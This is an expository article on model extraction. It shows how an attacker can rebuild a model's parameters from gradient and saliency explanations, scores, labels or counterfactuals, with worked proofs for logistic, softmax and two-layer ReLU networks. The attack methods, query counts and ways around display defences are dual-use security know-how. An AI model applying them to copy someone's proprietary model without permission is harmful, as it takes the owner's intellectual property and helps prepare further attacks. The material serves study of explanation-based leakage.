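# Reconstructing a model's parameters from gradient and saliency explanations

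## Input gradients, saliency maps and what copying a model means

Many organisations let outsiders send inputs to a machine-learning model and receive its outputs without giving them the model itself. Model extraction, which some papers call model stealing or model reconstruction, means building a copy of the model from these responses. Often the response is only a prediction, but some services also explain how much each part of the input mattered to the output, which can make copying much easier. The most basic explanation of a neural network is its input gradient, the rates at which the output changes as each feature of the input changes.

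Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) were the first to demonstrate that gradient explanations can be used to copy a model. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, presented at the 2019 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, they proved that certain small neural networks can be reconstructed completely from gradients, and showed experimentally that gradients speed up the copying of larger ones. They identified a tension between keeping a model secret and explaining its decisions. A company may want secrecy because the model has commercial value, because people could game a model they know, or because the model might leak its training data. But models now inform decisions in medicine, hiring and criminal justice, and secrecy increases the demand for explanations. Milli and colleagues described their explanation service as hypothetical.

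### Models, scores and the input gradient

A model is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns an output. Its parameters are the numbers inside it that are learned during training. The model under attack is the target model, and the one the attacker builds is the copy, which many papers call a "surrogate", "clone" or "extracted model".

Take a lender that scores loan applicants on three features: income $x_1$, debt $x_2$ and years in the current job $x_3$, each in some convenient unit. Its model computes

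$$z = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 0.5.$$

The model's four parameters are the weights $2$, $-1$ and $0.5$ and the constant $-0.5$, called the bias. An applicant with features $(1, 2, 2)$ gets the score $z = 0.5$. The lender converts this score to a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here it gives 0.62. The lender approves anyone whose probability is above 0.5. This kind of model is called a logistic regression.

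A model that sorts inputs into several classes computes one raw score $z_i$ per class. These raw scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Neural networks end in the same way, but first they pass the input through a stack of layers that alternate between weighted sums and a simple non-linear step. They can have millions of parameters.

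The input gradient, written $\nabla_x f(x)$, is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to each feature at one input. For the lender's raw score it is $(2, -1, 0.5)$ for every applicant. For the probability, each entry is multiplied by $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is 0.235 for this applicant, so the input gradient is $(0.470, -0.235, 0.118)$. Slightly more income would raise the probability, slightly more debt would lower it, and a small change in job tenure would affect it least.

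Training uses a different gradient. The developer measures the model's error on an example with a loss function, computes how the loss changes with each *parameter*, and adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. Suppose the applicant above repaid the loan, so the right answer was 1. With the usual loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the derivatives for the three weights are $(0.62 - 1)$ times the features, or about $(-0.38, -0.76, -0.76)$, and the derivative for the bias is $-0.38$. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) uses both gradients in a single attack and warns readers not to confuse them.

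The distinction matters because the two gradients reveal different information. In the lender's example, the input gradient is a multiple of the model's weights, and the parameter gradient is a multiple of the applicant's data. An outsider who sees input gradients therefore learns about the model, and for a linear model one gradient query, with its score, is enough to recover it. Parameter gradients instead reveal information about the people in the training set. The sizeable literature on rebuilding private training records from the gradients that computers exchange when they train a model jointly concerns parameter gradients. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of 25 attacks that exploit explanations, leaves that literature out of its core set because gradients exchanged during training do not serve as explanations.

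### Saliency maps and SmoothGrad

The lender's raw score has the same input gradient everywhere, but a deep network's input gradient varies across inputs, so the gradient at a photograph describes the network only near that photograph. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) turned this local description into a picture. In a linear model, the size of a weight is a fair measure of how much its pixel matters. The paper extended this reasoning by treating the network near a given image as if it were linear, with the input gradient in place of the weights.

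Their method takes one backward pass through the network. They differentiate the raw score of one class, not its softmax probability, with respect to every input value, and arrange the derivatives in the shape of the image. Then they take absolute values, and for a colour image they keep only the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. In the resulting saliency map, the brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score most.

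Drawing a saliency map from the gradient discards information that would help someone copy the model. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and its gradient has the same number. The map has 50,176 values, none of them negative, so someone who holds only the map cannot tell whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the class score. A service that returns the signed gradient and leaves the drawing to the user avoids this loss.

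Raw gradient maps look noisy, with scattered bright pixels that mean nothing to a human eye. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative itself jumps about over tiny distances, and showed an example in which it changes sharply between two images that look identical. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input several times, compute the gradient map of each noisy copy, and average:

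$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I).$$

Here $M_c(x)$ is the input gradient of the score for class $c$, $n$ is the number of noisy copies and $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye, since nobody has a correct map to compare with. They also capped the most extreme values when drawing a map. They reported that dropping the signs helps with photographs, but that a positive sign is a clue to the class for handwritten digits, because these are always white on black.

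SmoothGrad does not protect the lender's raw score, because every noisy copy of the input has the same gradient, $(2, -1, 0.5)$, and so does the average. In a deep network, the average mixes gradients from different points, but it is still a signed vector with one entry per input value. Milli and colleagues tested SmoothGrad in this form alongside the raw gradient.

Other explanation methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, which assign each input feature a share of the difference between the model's output and its output at some reference, and LIME, which fits a simple model around one input. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, point out that a gradient gives a direction in which to move the input, while SHAP and LIME give only a magnitude for each feature.

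### Three kinds of query and a count of numbers

What an attacker can learn depends first on what each query returns. A label query returns only the predicted class. A score query returns the model's output as probabilities or logits. A gradient query returns the input gradient, usually with the score.

| Query | Answer for the applicant $(1, 2, 2)$ | Answer for a 784-pixel digit, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
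| Label | approve | one of ten digits |
| Score | 0.62 | 10 numbers |
| Gradient | $(0.470, -0.235, 0.118)$, with the score 0.62 | 784 numbers for each class explained, with the scores |

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists finer grades of access, in which a service returns the top label with its confidence, the few most likely classes with theirs, all the probabilities, or the logits. The logarithms of the probabilities equal the logits up to one constant shared by all classes, and Miura and colleagues use this in their attack to convert probabilities back to logits. Services that return gradients also vary. The version that Miura and colleagues attack returns a separate gradient for every class, which would be 7,840 numbers for the ten digits.

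The two founding papers use the learning-theory term "membership query" differently. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) use it for a query that returns only a class label. Milli and colleagues use it for a query that returns the function's value, which is a score query. A statement about how many membership queries an attack needs can therefore describe two quite different attackers.

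Gradients should be so useful because, as the table shows, a score answer contains one number per class and a gradient answer contains one per feature, and most models have many more features than classes. To recover the parameters, an attacker needs roughly as many numbers as the model has parameters. The lender's model has four, so four score queries are enough if the answers are sufficiently precise. A yes-or-no label contains only one bit, so an attacker needs many more label queries.

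Milli and colleagues apply the same count to a network with $d$ features, one hidden layer of $h$ units and a single output. It has $dh$ weights going into the hidden layer and $h$ coming out, so $dh + h$ parameters in all. With $d = 784$ and $h = 100$, that is 78,500 parameters. An answer that gives the gradient and the score contains 785 numbers, so 100 such answers contain as many numbers as the network has parameters. An answer that gives only the score contains one number, so the attacker would need 78,500 of them to match that count.

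Counting gives a lower bound on the number of queries but no method for reconstructing the model. Two gradient queries close together in a ReLU network often return the same vector, in which case the second is wasted. Gradients can also be approximated from precise scores. For example, raising the applicant's income from 1 to 1.01 increases the probability from 0.62246 to 0.62715. Dividing the difference by 0.01 gives 0.469, close to the first entry of the input gradient, 0.470. Doing this for every feature takes $d$ extra score queries. One gradient query therefore provides what would otherwise take $d + 1$ score queries, and this saving is most of its advantage.

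### What counts as a copy

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. Thieves want a model that does the same work as the target, while attackers on reconnaissance want a stand-in they can use to prepare another attack, such as finding inputs that fool the target. The goals below are ordered from hardest to easiest.

Parameter recovery means finding the target's weights, up to changes that leave its function the same. Nobody can recover the exact weights by querying the model, because different weights can give the same output for every input. In a ReLU network, for example, the output does not change if one doubles the weights and bias that feed a hidden unit and halves the weights that leave it. Reordering the hidden units also leaves the output unchanged.

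A copy is functionally equivalent to the target model if it gives the same output on every possible input, even if its weights differ. Testing cannot establish this in general. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. A claim of functional equivalence therefore needs a proof that the attack produces an equivalent model.

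Fidelity, a less demanding standard, is the share of test inputs on which the copy and the target predict the same class. Accuracy is the share on which the copy predicts the correct class, whatever the target predicts.

A copy's accuracy and fidelity can easily differ. Suppose the lender's model judges ten past applicants and gets eight right, with mistakes on the first and second. A copy also gets eight right, but its mistakes are on the third and fourth. Both are 80 per cent accurate, but they disagree about the first four applicants, so the copy's fidelity is 60 per cent. A copy that got all ten right would still have a fidelity of only 80 per cent, because it would not reproduce the target's two mistakes. It would be the better model for a thief, but the wrong one for someone who wants to know which bad loans this lender will approve.

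The gap also appears in practice. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies from one target's answers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, varying only the randomness of training. For models about 90 per cent accurate, agreement was 93.4 per cent on test pictures and 60.2 per cent on random pixels. Fixing the random seeds raised the figure on test pictures only to 93.7. A copy made by imitation therefore matches its target least on inputs unlike its training data, and high agreement on ordinary test data is weak evidence of functional equivalence.

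Milli and colleagues use "reconstruct" in two senses. In their theorem, it means producing a functionally equivalent model. Their experiments instead measure the copy's accuracy on 10,000 test images with true labels, so a statement there that ten gradient queries sufficed means that the copy became about as good at the task as the original, not that it made the same mistakes. Oksuz and colleagues caution the whole field that high accuracy can go with low agreement when two models generalise differently.

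### Hidden parameters, open gradients

Security papers usually classify attackers by whether the target model is white-box or black-box. Tramèr and colleagues call a model white-box if users can download it in a usable form, and black-box if they can only access it through a prediction interface. This distinction worked well enough when services returned labels and probabilities.

If the lender also returns the input gradient with each decision, the model is still a black box by that definition, because its four parameters stay on the lender's server and nobody can download them. Yet the first gradient returned equals the three weights times a known factor. Papers still use the term for cases like this. Magara and colleagues (2026), for example, call their target a black box even where each query also returns an explanation.

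Oksuz and colleagues propose separating model knowledge from interface disclosure. Model knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the parameters, architecture and training data, while interface disclosure covers what the deployed system returns. The two vary independently. In the attacks of Milli and colleagues, the model is unknown but the interface reveals a great deal about it. Calling this setting "black-box" understates what the interface reveals, but "white-box" claims too much, since the attacker doesn't have the parameters and may never recover them exactly if the network is deep. Oksuz and colleagues would have a paper state the attacker's goal, model knowledge, the form of the predictions, how the attacker obtains explanations, any auxiliary data and the query budget. They treat two attacks as comparable only where the items relevant to their goals match.

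## Proofs for linear and logistic models

A service that returns gradients of a linear model gives away the whole model in its first answer, and the proof is one line long. Write the model as $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with the weights in the vector $w$ and the bias $b$; $w \cdot x$ is the sum of each feature times its weight. Raising feature $x_i$ by a small amount raises the output by $w_i$ times that amount, whatever the other features are. Therefore

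$$\nabla_x f(x) = w \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

One gradient query at any input $x$ returns all the weights $w$, and the score $f(x)$ returned with it gives the bias, since $b = f(x) - w \cdot x$.

Linear models are the easiest to copy, which matters in practice because they are also the easiest for regulators to accept. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that linear models remain in wide use because people can interpret them, and that fields such as banking often restrict nonlinear predictors.

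### Logistic regression from one answer

When the service returns a probability, $f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, the sigmoid shrinks the gradient as it did for the lender's applicant, and the chain rule gives $\nabla f = f(1-f)\,w$. The attacker holds both the gradient and the score, and can divide:

$$w = \frac{\nabla f(x)}{f(x)\,(1-f(x))}, \qquad b = \ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)} - w \cdot x.$$

The logarithm in the formula for $b$ turns the probability back into the raw score.

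If the lender keeps the weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$ but lowers the bias to $-1$, an applicant with features $(1, 1, 2)$ gets a raw score of $1$ and a probability of 0.731. The service returns that probability and the gradient $(0.393, -0.197, 0.098)$. The attacker divides the gradient by $0.731 \times 0.269 = 0.1966$ to get the weights $(1.999, -1.002, 0.498)$. The raw score is $\ln(0.731/0.269) = 1.000$, and subtracting $w \cdot x$ leaves a bias of $-0.994$. Rounding to three decimals causes the small errors. Without the probability, this gradient would give only the ratios between the weights, because $f(1-f)$ could be anything up to 0.25.

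The argument requires gradients with respect to the features that the attacker sends. The attack still works if the service rescales those features. For example, if the service divides income by 1,000, the attacker finds a weight a thousandth the size, and the copy works directly on unscaled income. Binning interferes with the attack because the model receives only the range that a number falls in. Its output does not change within a range, so its gradient with respect to the original number is zero almost everywhere. Tramèr and colleagues describe how Amazon's service binned numeric features by default in 2016.

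### Models with several classes

Let a model with $K$ classes compute the raw scores $z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$ and convert them to probabilities with the softmax. Taking logarithms gives $\ln p_k = z_k - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating both sides gives $\nabla p_k / p_k = w_k - \sum_j p_j w_j$, and so

$$\nabla p_k = p_k\,\bigl(w_k - \bar w(x)\bigr), \qquad \bar w(x) = \sum_j p_j w_j.$$

The map for class $k$ is proportional to the difference between that class's weights, $w_k$, and the probability-weighted average of all classes' weights, using the probabilities at this input. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), a paper on saliency maps for image classifiers, gives the general rule for deep networks, where the gradient of the raw score replaces $w_k$.

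An attacker cannot recover the exact $w_k$ from probabilities. Adding the same vector $c$ to every $w_k$ adds $c \cdot x$ to every raw score, and the softmax cancels this shared term. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between the classes' weights, as *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) notes, so an attacker needs to find the weights only up to a common shift.

The gradient maps for all classes at one input $x$, together with the class probabilities, are enough to copy a multiclass logistic model. Dividing each map by its class probability gives $\hat w_k = \nabla p_k / p_k = w_k - \bar w(x)$, the true weights minus a vector shared by all classes. With biases $\hat b_k = \ln p_k - \hat w_k \cdot x$, the copy gives the same probabilities as the target on every input.

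Suppose a model with two features and three classes gives the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at some input, with the maps $(0.25, -0.15)$, $(-0.15, 0.21)$ and $(-0.10, -0.06)$. Dividing each map by the probability of its class gives $(0.5, -0.3)$, $(-0.5, 0.7)$ and $(-0.5, -0.3)$. Subtracting the last vector from all three gives $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, which are the weights used to construct this example.

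The three maps add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. An attacker can therefore work out the last map from the others, so $K-1$ answers suffice when each explains only one class. Fewer are not enough when features greatly outnumber classes. For example, with 784 features and ten classes, the attacker must find $9 \times 785 = 7{,}065$ numbers, but eight answers contain at most $8 \times 793 = 6{,}344$ independent ones.

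A service may also explain only the predicted class. The attacker then sends $K-1$ inputs, each with a different predicted class. Each explanation gives one equation, $\nabla p_k / p_k = w_k - \sum_j p_j w_j$, in which the probabilities are known. Adding the same vector to every class's weights doesn't change the probabilities, so the attacker can set the remaining class's weights to zero. This leaves $K-1$ equations for $K-1$ unknown vectors. They always have exactly one solution, because in each equation the coefficient of $w_k$, which is $1-p_k$, is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other coefficients.

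If the service differentiates raw scores, as Simonyan and colleagues recommended for saliency maps, the map for class $k$ is $w_k$. These maps need not add up to zero, so the attacker needs all $K$ of them.

### The same models from scores or labels

An attacker without gradients can still solve for a linear model, but needs more queries. Tramèr and colleagues convert each returned probability back to a raw score, so each query gives a linear equation in $w$ and $b$. A logistic regression on $d$ features has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ random inputs are enough to solve for them, and the attacker can send them in one batch. In tests on models trained on public two-class data sets, the copies agreed with the targets on every tested input, and the probabilities differed by less than $10^{-9}$. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, whereas one gradient answer would have been enough.

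For softmax models they used $K(d+1)$ queries, one for each parameter, which came to 260 on average and 650 for the largest model. They describe the equations as non-linear, with no analytic solution, and fit the copy by iterative optimisation. If the probabilities are precise, $d+1$ queries are enough, which is 65 instead of 650 for their largest model. The logarithm of the ratio of two softmax probabilities is $(w_k - w_j) \cdot x + b_k - b_j$, which is linear in the unknowns, so each score query gives $K-1$ linear equations.

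When the service returns only labels, the attacker must search for the decision boundary, where the raw score is zero. Tramèr and colleagues tested a method that Lowd and Meek published in 2005. It starts from one refused and one approved input, queries the point halfway between them, keeps the half in which the decision changes, and repeats. In the lender's model, the input $(0, 0, 0)$ leads to a refusal. Searching from there along one feature at a time, the attacker finds that the decision flips at an income of 0.5, a debt of $-1$ or a job tenure of 2. If the service rejects negative debt, the search can start from another input. The weights are proportional to the reciprocals of the three flip points, which are $2$, $-1$ and $0.5$.

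Labels alone do not determine the overall scale of the weights and bias. A lender with the weights $(4, -2, 1)$ and the bias $-2$ makes the same decision about every applicant, but gives the applicant $(1, 1, 2)$ a probability of 0.881 instead of 0.731. Tramèr and colleagues also needed about 2,050 label queries on average, fifty times as many as with scores. Repeatedly retraining a copy on inputs near the copy's own decision boundary took 827 queries to reach more than 99 per cent agreement with the original model. Lowd and Meek's method does not work with more than two classes, and retraining in that case took 26,000 queries on average to pass 99.9 per cent agreement.

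Some services explain a refusal with a counterfactual, a nearby input that would have changed the decision. For linear models, a counterfactual reveals almost as much as a gradient. If the service returns the nearest one by straight-line distance, the step from the original input to the counterfactual is parallel to $w$, and the counterfactual lies on the boundary. Otto and colleagues prove that one such counterfactual determines the boundary exactly, whereas other distance measures, such as the sum of absolute changes, can require one more counterfactual than there are features. *DualCF* (2022) treats counterfactuals that overshoot the boundary, and proves that one of them, together with its own counterfactual, gives a copy with the same labels everywhere. Neither method recovers the scale, so the copy reproduces decisions but not probabilities.

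### One query against 784

Milli and colleagues report that one gradient query identifies their one-layer network on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, whereas score queries would take 784. They justify this in a footnote with the formula $w = \nabla f/(f(1-f))$ for a model $f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x)$ with 784 weights and no bias. But that model has only two classes, and they describe the network they trained as a multinomial logistic regression, which for MNIST means ten classes. Without biases, a ten-class model has 7,840 weights, or 7,056 once the shift common to all classes is removed, while a single gradient map contains only 784 numbers.

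The count of 784 score queries is right for both models, because each query to the ten-class model supplies nine equations and $7{,}056 / 9 = 784$. The count of one gradient query is right for ten classes only if the query returns the maps of at least nine classes. The paper writes its gradient loss as if the model had a single output and does not state how many maps each query returned. The measured result suggests that each query returned all ten, since a copy trained on one query did as well as the original, and one class's map could hardly be enough to tell ten digits apart.

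The table gives the counts for models of this size with biases included. The last row is an extrapolation from the rates that Tramèr and colleagues measured on smaller models.

| Answer to each query | Two classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and a map for every class | 1 | 1 |
| Scores and a map for one class | 1 | 9 |
| Scores | 785 | 785 |
| Label | about 39,000 | about 785,000 |

### What a display removes

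So far the attacker has received the raw gradient. Users more often see a processed version, and Oksuz and colleagues warn that processed gradients do not always leak as much as raw ones. Milli and colleagues did not measure how much the usual steps for drawing a saliency map reduce this leakage, because even their SmoothGrad outputs kept their signs. For linear models, the reduction can be calculated exactly.

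Normalising divides the map by its largest absolute value, so the lender's applicant sees $(1, -0.5, 0.25)$. This keeps the ratios between the weights but loses their scale, which one more score is enough to recover. Lowering the applicant's income from 1 to 0 drops the probability from 0.731 to 0.269, so the raw score falls by 2. The income weight is therefore 2, and the ratios give the other weights as $-1$ and $0.5$. SmoothGrad also loses the scale when applied to a two-class probability, because the average gradient over noisy inputs is $w$ multiplied by an unknown factor. A display that stretches the values to run from 0 to 1 loses the zero point as well, so the attacker needs two more scores.

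In a softmax model, a service might normalise each class's map separately, removing $K$ different scales. The original maps sum to zero, and if the $K$ maps have no other linear relation between them, this relation determines their relative scales. One more score again determines the rest.

Absolute values remove the signs. The applicant now sees $(0.393, 0.197, 0.098)$, which together with the score gives the sizes of the weights as 2, 1 and 0.5. Common sense suggests the signs for income and debt, but the applicant can measure all three signs with one more score. Raising the features by 0.5, 2 and 8 changes the raw score by plus or minus 1, plus or minus 2 and plus or minus 4. The eight combinations give eight different totals, and the observed change of 3 can only be $1 - 2 + 4$. The number of signs that one score can settle depends on its precision. A probability with four decimals has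 about 10,000 possible values, enough for 13 signs, so a model with 784 pixels would need at least about 60 further scores, still far fewer than 784.

Keeping only the largest of the three colour values at each pixel hinders the attack much more. For a two-class linear model on 224 by 224 colour images, the attacker learns the sizes of only a third of the weights, and not which colour each belongs to. More maps don't help, because every input produces the same map up to scale. By a count of unknowns, the attacker still needs about 100,000 scores, compared with 150,529 without any map. A softmax model is less well protected when the service explains probabilities, because $\bar w(x)$ changes with the input and each new map therefore adds some information.

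Rounding causes the largest errors where the model is confident. With three decimals, each entry of the gradient can be off by 0.0005, and the attacker divides that error by $f(1-f)$. The resulting error in a weight is at most 0.002 at a probability of 0.5, but can reach 0.05 at 0.99 and 5 at 0.9999, which is too large for the estimate to be useful for the lender's model. The attacker should therefore pick inputs near the boundary, and can narrow the weights further by combining gradients from several inputs, because their rounding errors differ. Combining them doesn't help if the service normalises before it rounds, because a two-class model then returns the same numbers for every input. A saliency map in 256 shades of grey still gives each weight to within about 0.2 per cent of the largest one, though the smallest weights round to zero.

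Rounding the scores has a similar effect on equation solving. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded the probabilities of softmax models to four or five decimals, extraction worked as well as before. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but it still did far better than extraction using only labels.

A top-$k$ display lists only the $k$ features with the largest gradients. The attacker gets those weights as before, and knows that no hidden weight is larger than the smallest one shown. Finding the remaining $d-k$ weights takes $d-k$ more scores. If the lender shows only income and debt, one more query with a different job tenure gives the remaining weight. Queries at other inputs show the same features, because their order never changes in a two-class linear model. The order can change when the display ranks features by contribution, as with SHAP and integrated gradients, which on a linear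 model multiply each weight by the feature's distance from a reference value. An attacker can then move a hidden feature into the list by giving it an extreme value, and collect all the weights in about $d/k$ queries.

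## The proof for two-layer ReLU networks

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so one answer reveals all its weights. A ReLU network is linear only in pieces, and a gradient describes just the piece that contains the input. Milli and colleagues proved that an attacker can still recover a network with one hidden layer exactly, by comparing the gradients of neighbouring pieces. Their target model is

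$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0),$$

with $d$ input features and $h$ hidden units. The vector $A_i$ holds the weights going into unit $i$. It is called a row, because the paper stacks these vectors into a matrix. The number $w_i$ is the weight from unit $i$ to the output. The ReLU function $\max(z, 0)$ keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a unit affects the output only where $A_i \cdot x > 0$. The unit is "on" there and "off" elsewhere.

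By the theorem, the attacker has probability at least $1-\delta$ of obtaining a functionally equivalent copy with $O(h \log \frac{h}{\delta})$ queries that return the gradient and the score. The notation $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times". The bound does not depend on the input dimension $d$, so it is the same for an image model with 150,528 inputs as for one with 784 if they have equally many hidden units. The probability comes from the attacker's random choices, so the result applies to every network that meets the assumptions, however its owner trained it. Jagielski and colleagues noted that nobody had implemented the attack, so the evidence for it is the proof.

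### Which assumptions are harmless

The paper assumes every row has length 1. This loses no generality, because rescaling a unit's weights can always bring its row to length 1 without changing the function. A unit with $w_i = 0$ can be dropped.

It also assumes that no two rows are collinear. Two units whose rows point in the same direction switch on together, so a single unit with the sum of their output weights computes the same function. The proof needs a quantitative version of this assumption, $|A_i \cdot A_j| \le 1 - c$ for some $c > 0$. For perpendicular rows $c$ can be as large as 1, and it approaches 0 as two rows become nearly parallel. The number of queries depends on $c$, although the theorem's statement does not show this dependence.

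The third assumption is that the rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. At most $d$ vectors in a $d$-dimensional space can be linearly independent, so the theorem covers only networks with $h \le d$. Jagielski and colleagues made the same assumption for networks whose input dimension exceeded the number of hidden units by at least 100. They considered dependent rows exceedingly unlikely in such networks and found none in the ones they trained. But many practical networks have more hidden units than inputs, so they cannot satisfy the assumption.

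The formula also has no biases, which the paper doesn't list as an assumption. The boundary where a unit switches, $A_i \cdot x = 0$, therefore passes through the origin. The score also gives no information beyond the gradient, since $f(x) = x \cdot \nabla f(x)$ at any input off the boundaries. Reconstructing a network with biases requires the score as well.

Finally, the attacker must receive exact gradients of the raw output and be able to send any vector of real numbers. If the service instead returns a sigmoid probability $f$ and its gradient, the attacker can divide that gradient by $f(1-f)$, as with logistic regression. Limits on the input are harder to get around. For example, an image service may accept only pixel values between 0 and 1. Comparing gradients can't isolate a unit that never switches within that range, though the unit acts as a linear term there.

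### Searching along a line

At any input off the boundaries, the gradient is the sum of the contributions of the units that are on:

$$\nabla f(x) = \sum_{i \,:\, A_i \cdot x > 0} w_i A_i.$$

The gradient depends on $x$ only through the pattern of on and off units. Inputs with the same pattern form a cell, within which the gradient is constant. Crossing the boundary of unit $i$ changes the gradient by $w_iA_i$ if the unit switches on and by $-w_iA_i$ if it switches off. The difference between the gradients on the two sides contains all $d$ of the unit's incoming weights, so the query count does not depend on $d$.

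The attacker therefore needs $h$ pairs of inputs, each pair separated by a single boundary. Milli and colleagues find them all on one random line, $u + tv$, where the entries of $u$ and $v$ come from a standard normal distribution. Along this line $A_i \cdot (u + tv)$ is a linear function of $t$, so each unit switches exactly once, at the change point

$$t_i = -\frac{A_i \cdot u}{A_i \cdot v}.$$

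The attacker looks for these points by binary search between $t = -l$ and $t = l$, down to a resolution $r$:

1. Query the gradient at both ends of the interval and at its midpoint.
2. If the gradients at the left end and the midpoint differ, keep the left half. If they are equal but the midpoint and the right end differ, keep the right half.
3. Repeat until the interval is no longer than $r$, then subtract the gradient at its left end from the gradient at its right end and store the difference.
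4. Start again from the right end of that short interval, and stop after $h$ searches.

Each halving costs one new gradient query, because the attacker already has the gradients at the ends.

The comparison in step 2 is reliable because the rows $A_i$ are linearly independent. If some units switch between two points on the line, the gradients at those points differ by a sum of terms $\pm w_iA_i$ with nonzero $w_i$. This sum can't be zero, so equal gradients mean that no unit switched between the points.

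The attempt can fail if a change point lies outside the interval from $-l$ to $l$, or if two change points are so close that one short interval contains both. In either case, the attacker can find fewer than $h$ differences, so a later search encounters equal gradients and stops with an error. An attacker who knows $h$ can then draw a new line and try again.

### A worked example

Take a network with two features and two hidden units,

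$$f(x) = 3\max(x_1, 0) - 2\max(x_2, 0),$$

and the line $(-1, -2) + t(1, 1)$. At position $t$ the input is $(t-1,\, t-2)$, so the first unit switches on at $t = 1$ and the second at $t = 2$. The gradient is $(0,0)$ before $t = 1$, $(3, 0)$ between the two points and $(3, -2)$ after $t = 2$. With $l = 5$ and $r = 0.5$, the searches run as follows.

| Interval | Midpoint | Gradient at midpoint | Half kept |
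|---|---|---|---|
| $-5$ to $5$ | 0 | $(0, 0)$ | right |
| 0 to 5 | 2.5 | $(3, -2)$ | left |
| 0 to 2.5 | 1.25 | $(3, 0)$ | left |
| 0 to 1.25 | 0.625 | $(0, 0)$ | right |
| 0.625 to 1.25 | 0.9375 | $(0, 0)$ | right: difference $(3, 0)$ |
| 1.25 to 5 | 3.125 | $(3, -2)$ | left |
| 1.25 to 3.125 | 2.1875 | $(3, -2)$ | left |
| 1.25 to 2.1875 | 1.71875 | $(3, 0)$ | right: difference $(0, -2)$ |

The attacker has made ten gradient queries, including those at the two ends, to find four incoming weights, which is inefficient. But if the two units had 784 input features each and the same change points, the same ten queries would be enough to find all 1,568 incoming weights.

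The attacker does not yet know which side of its boundary each unit is active on. The gradient difference $(3,0)$ fits either a unit computing $3\max(x_1, 0)$ that switched on or one computing $3\max(-x_1, 0)$ that switched off. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, explain that a row and its negative break the function's linearity at the same inputs. Comparing gradients across a boundary therefore can't distinguish them.

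Milli and colleagues settle the signs with $2h$ score queries. Call the stored differences $z_1, \dots, z_h$, and write the unknown function with both versions of every unit:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \bigl[\, p_i \max(z_i \cdot x, 0) + q_i \max(-z_i \cdot x, 0) \,\bigr].$$

For each unit, one of $p_i$ and $q_i$ is $1$ or $-1$ and the other is $0$. Every score gives one linear equation in these $2h$ unknowns. The attacker picks $h$ inputs from a single cell, along with their negatives. The equations then split into two separate blocks of $h$, and each block has a unique solution if the $h \times h$ matrix with entries $z_i \cdot x_j$ is invertible. Inputs that make it invertible always exist when the rows are independent.

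In the example, the scores at $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ are $4$ and $-1$, and the scores at their negatives are both $0$. The first two scores give $6p_1 + 2q_2 = 4$ and $3p_1 + 4q_2 = -1$, so $p_1 = 1$ and $q_2 = -1$. The other two give $q_1 = p_2 = 0$. The copy is therefore $\max(3x_1, 0) - \max(2x_2, 0)$, which equals the target everywhere.

These extra queries are not strictly necessary, because the search has already collected enough information. The gradient at the left end of the line is the sum of $w_iA_i$ over the units that are on there, which are exactly the units that later switch off. Since the differences are independent, that gradient is a unique combination of them, which shows which units were on. In the example, the left gradient is $(0,0)$, so both units were off at the start and switched on later. The sign of $w_i$ is the sign of $z_i \cdot v$, because a positive output weight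 makes the slope along the line increase at the change point. Here $(3,0)\cdot(1,1) = 3$ and $(0,-2)\cdot(1,1) = -2$, so the first output weight is positive and the second is negative.

### Where independence is needed

Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, show how the search breaks when the rows are dependent. Their example is a "bump", a function that is zero except on a short interval. It uses biases, but the same thing can happen without them. Consider

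$$f(x) = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0) + \max(x_1 - 2x_2, 0) - \max(2x_1 - 3x_2, 0),$$

in which the third row is the sum of the first two. On the line $(t, 1)$ this function is zero up to $t = 1$, rises to $0.5$ at $t = 1.5$, falls back to zero at $t = 2$ and stays there. The gradient is $(0,0)$ on both sides of the bump. An attacker who searches from $-8$ to $8$ finds equal gradients at both ends and at the midpoint, and stops with an error although three units switch in between.

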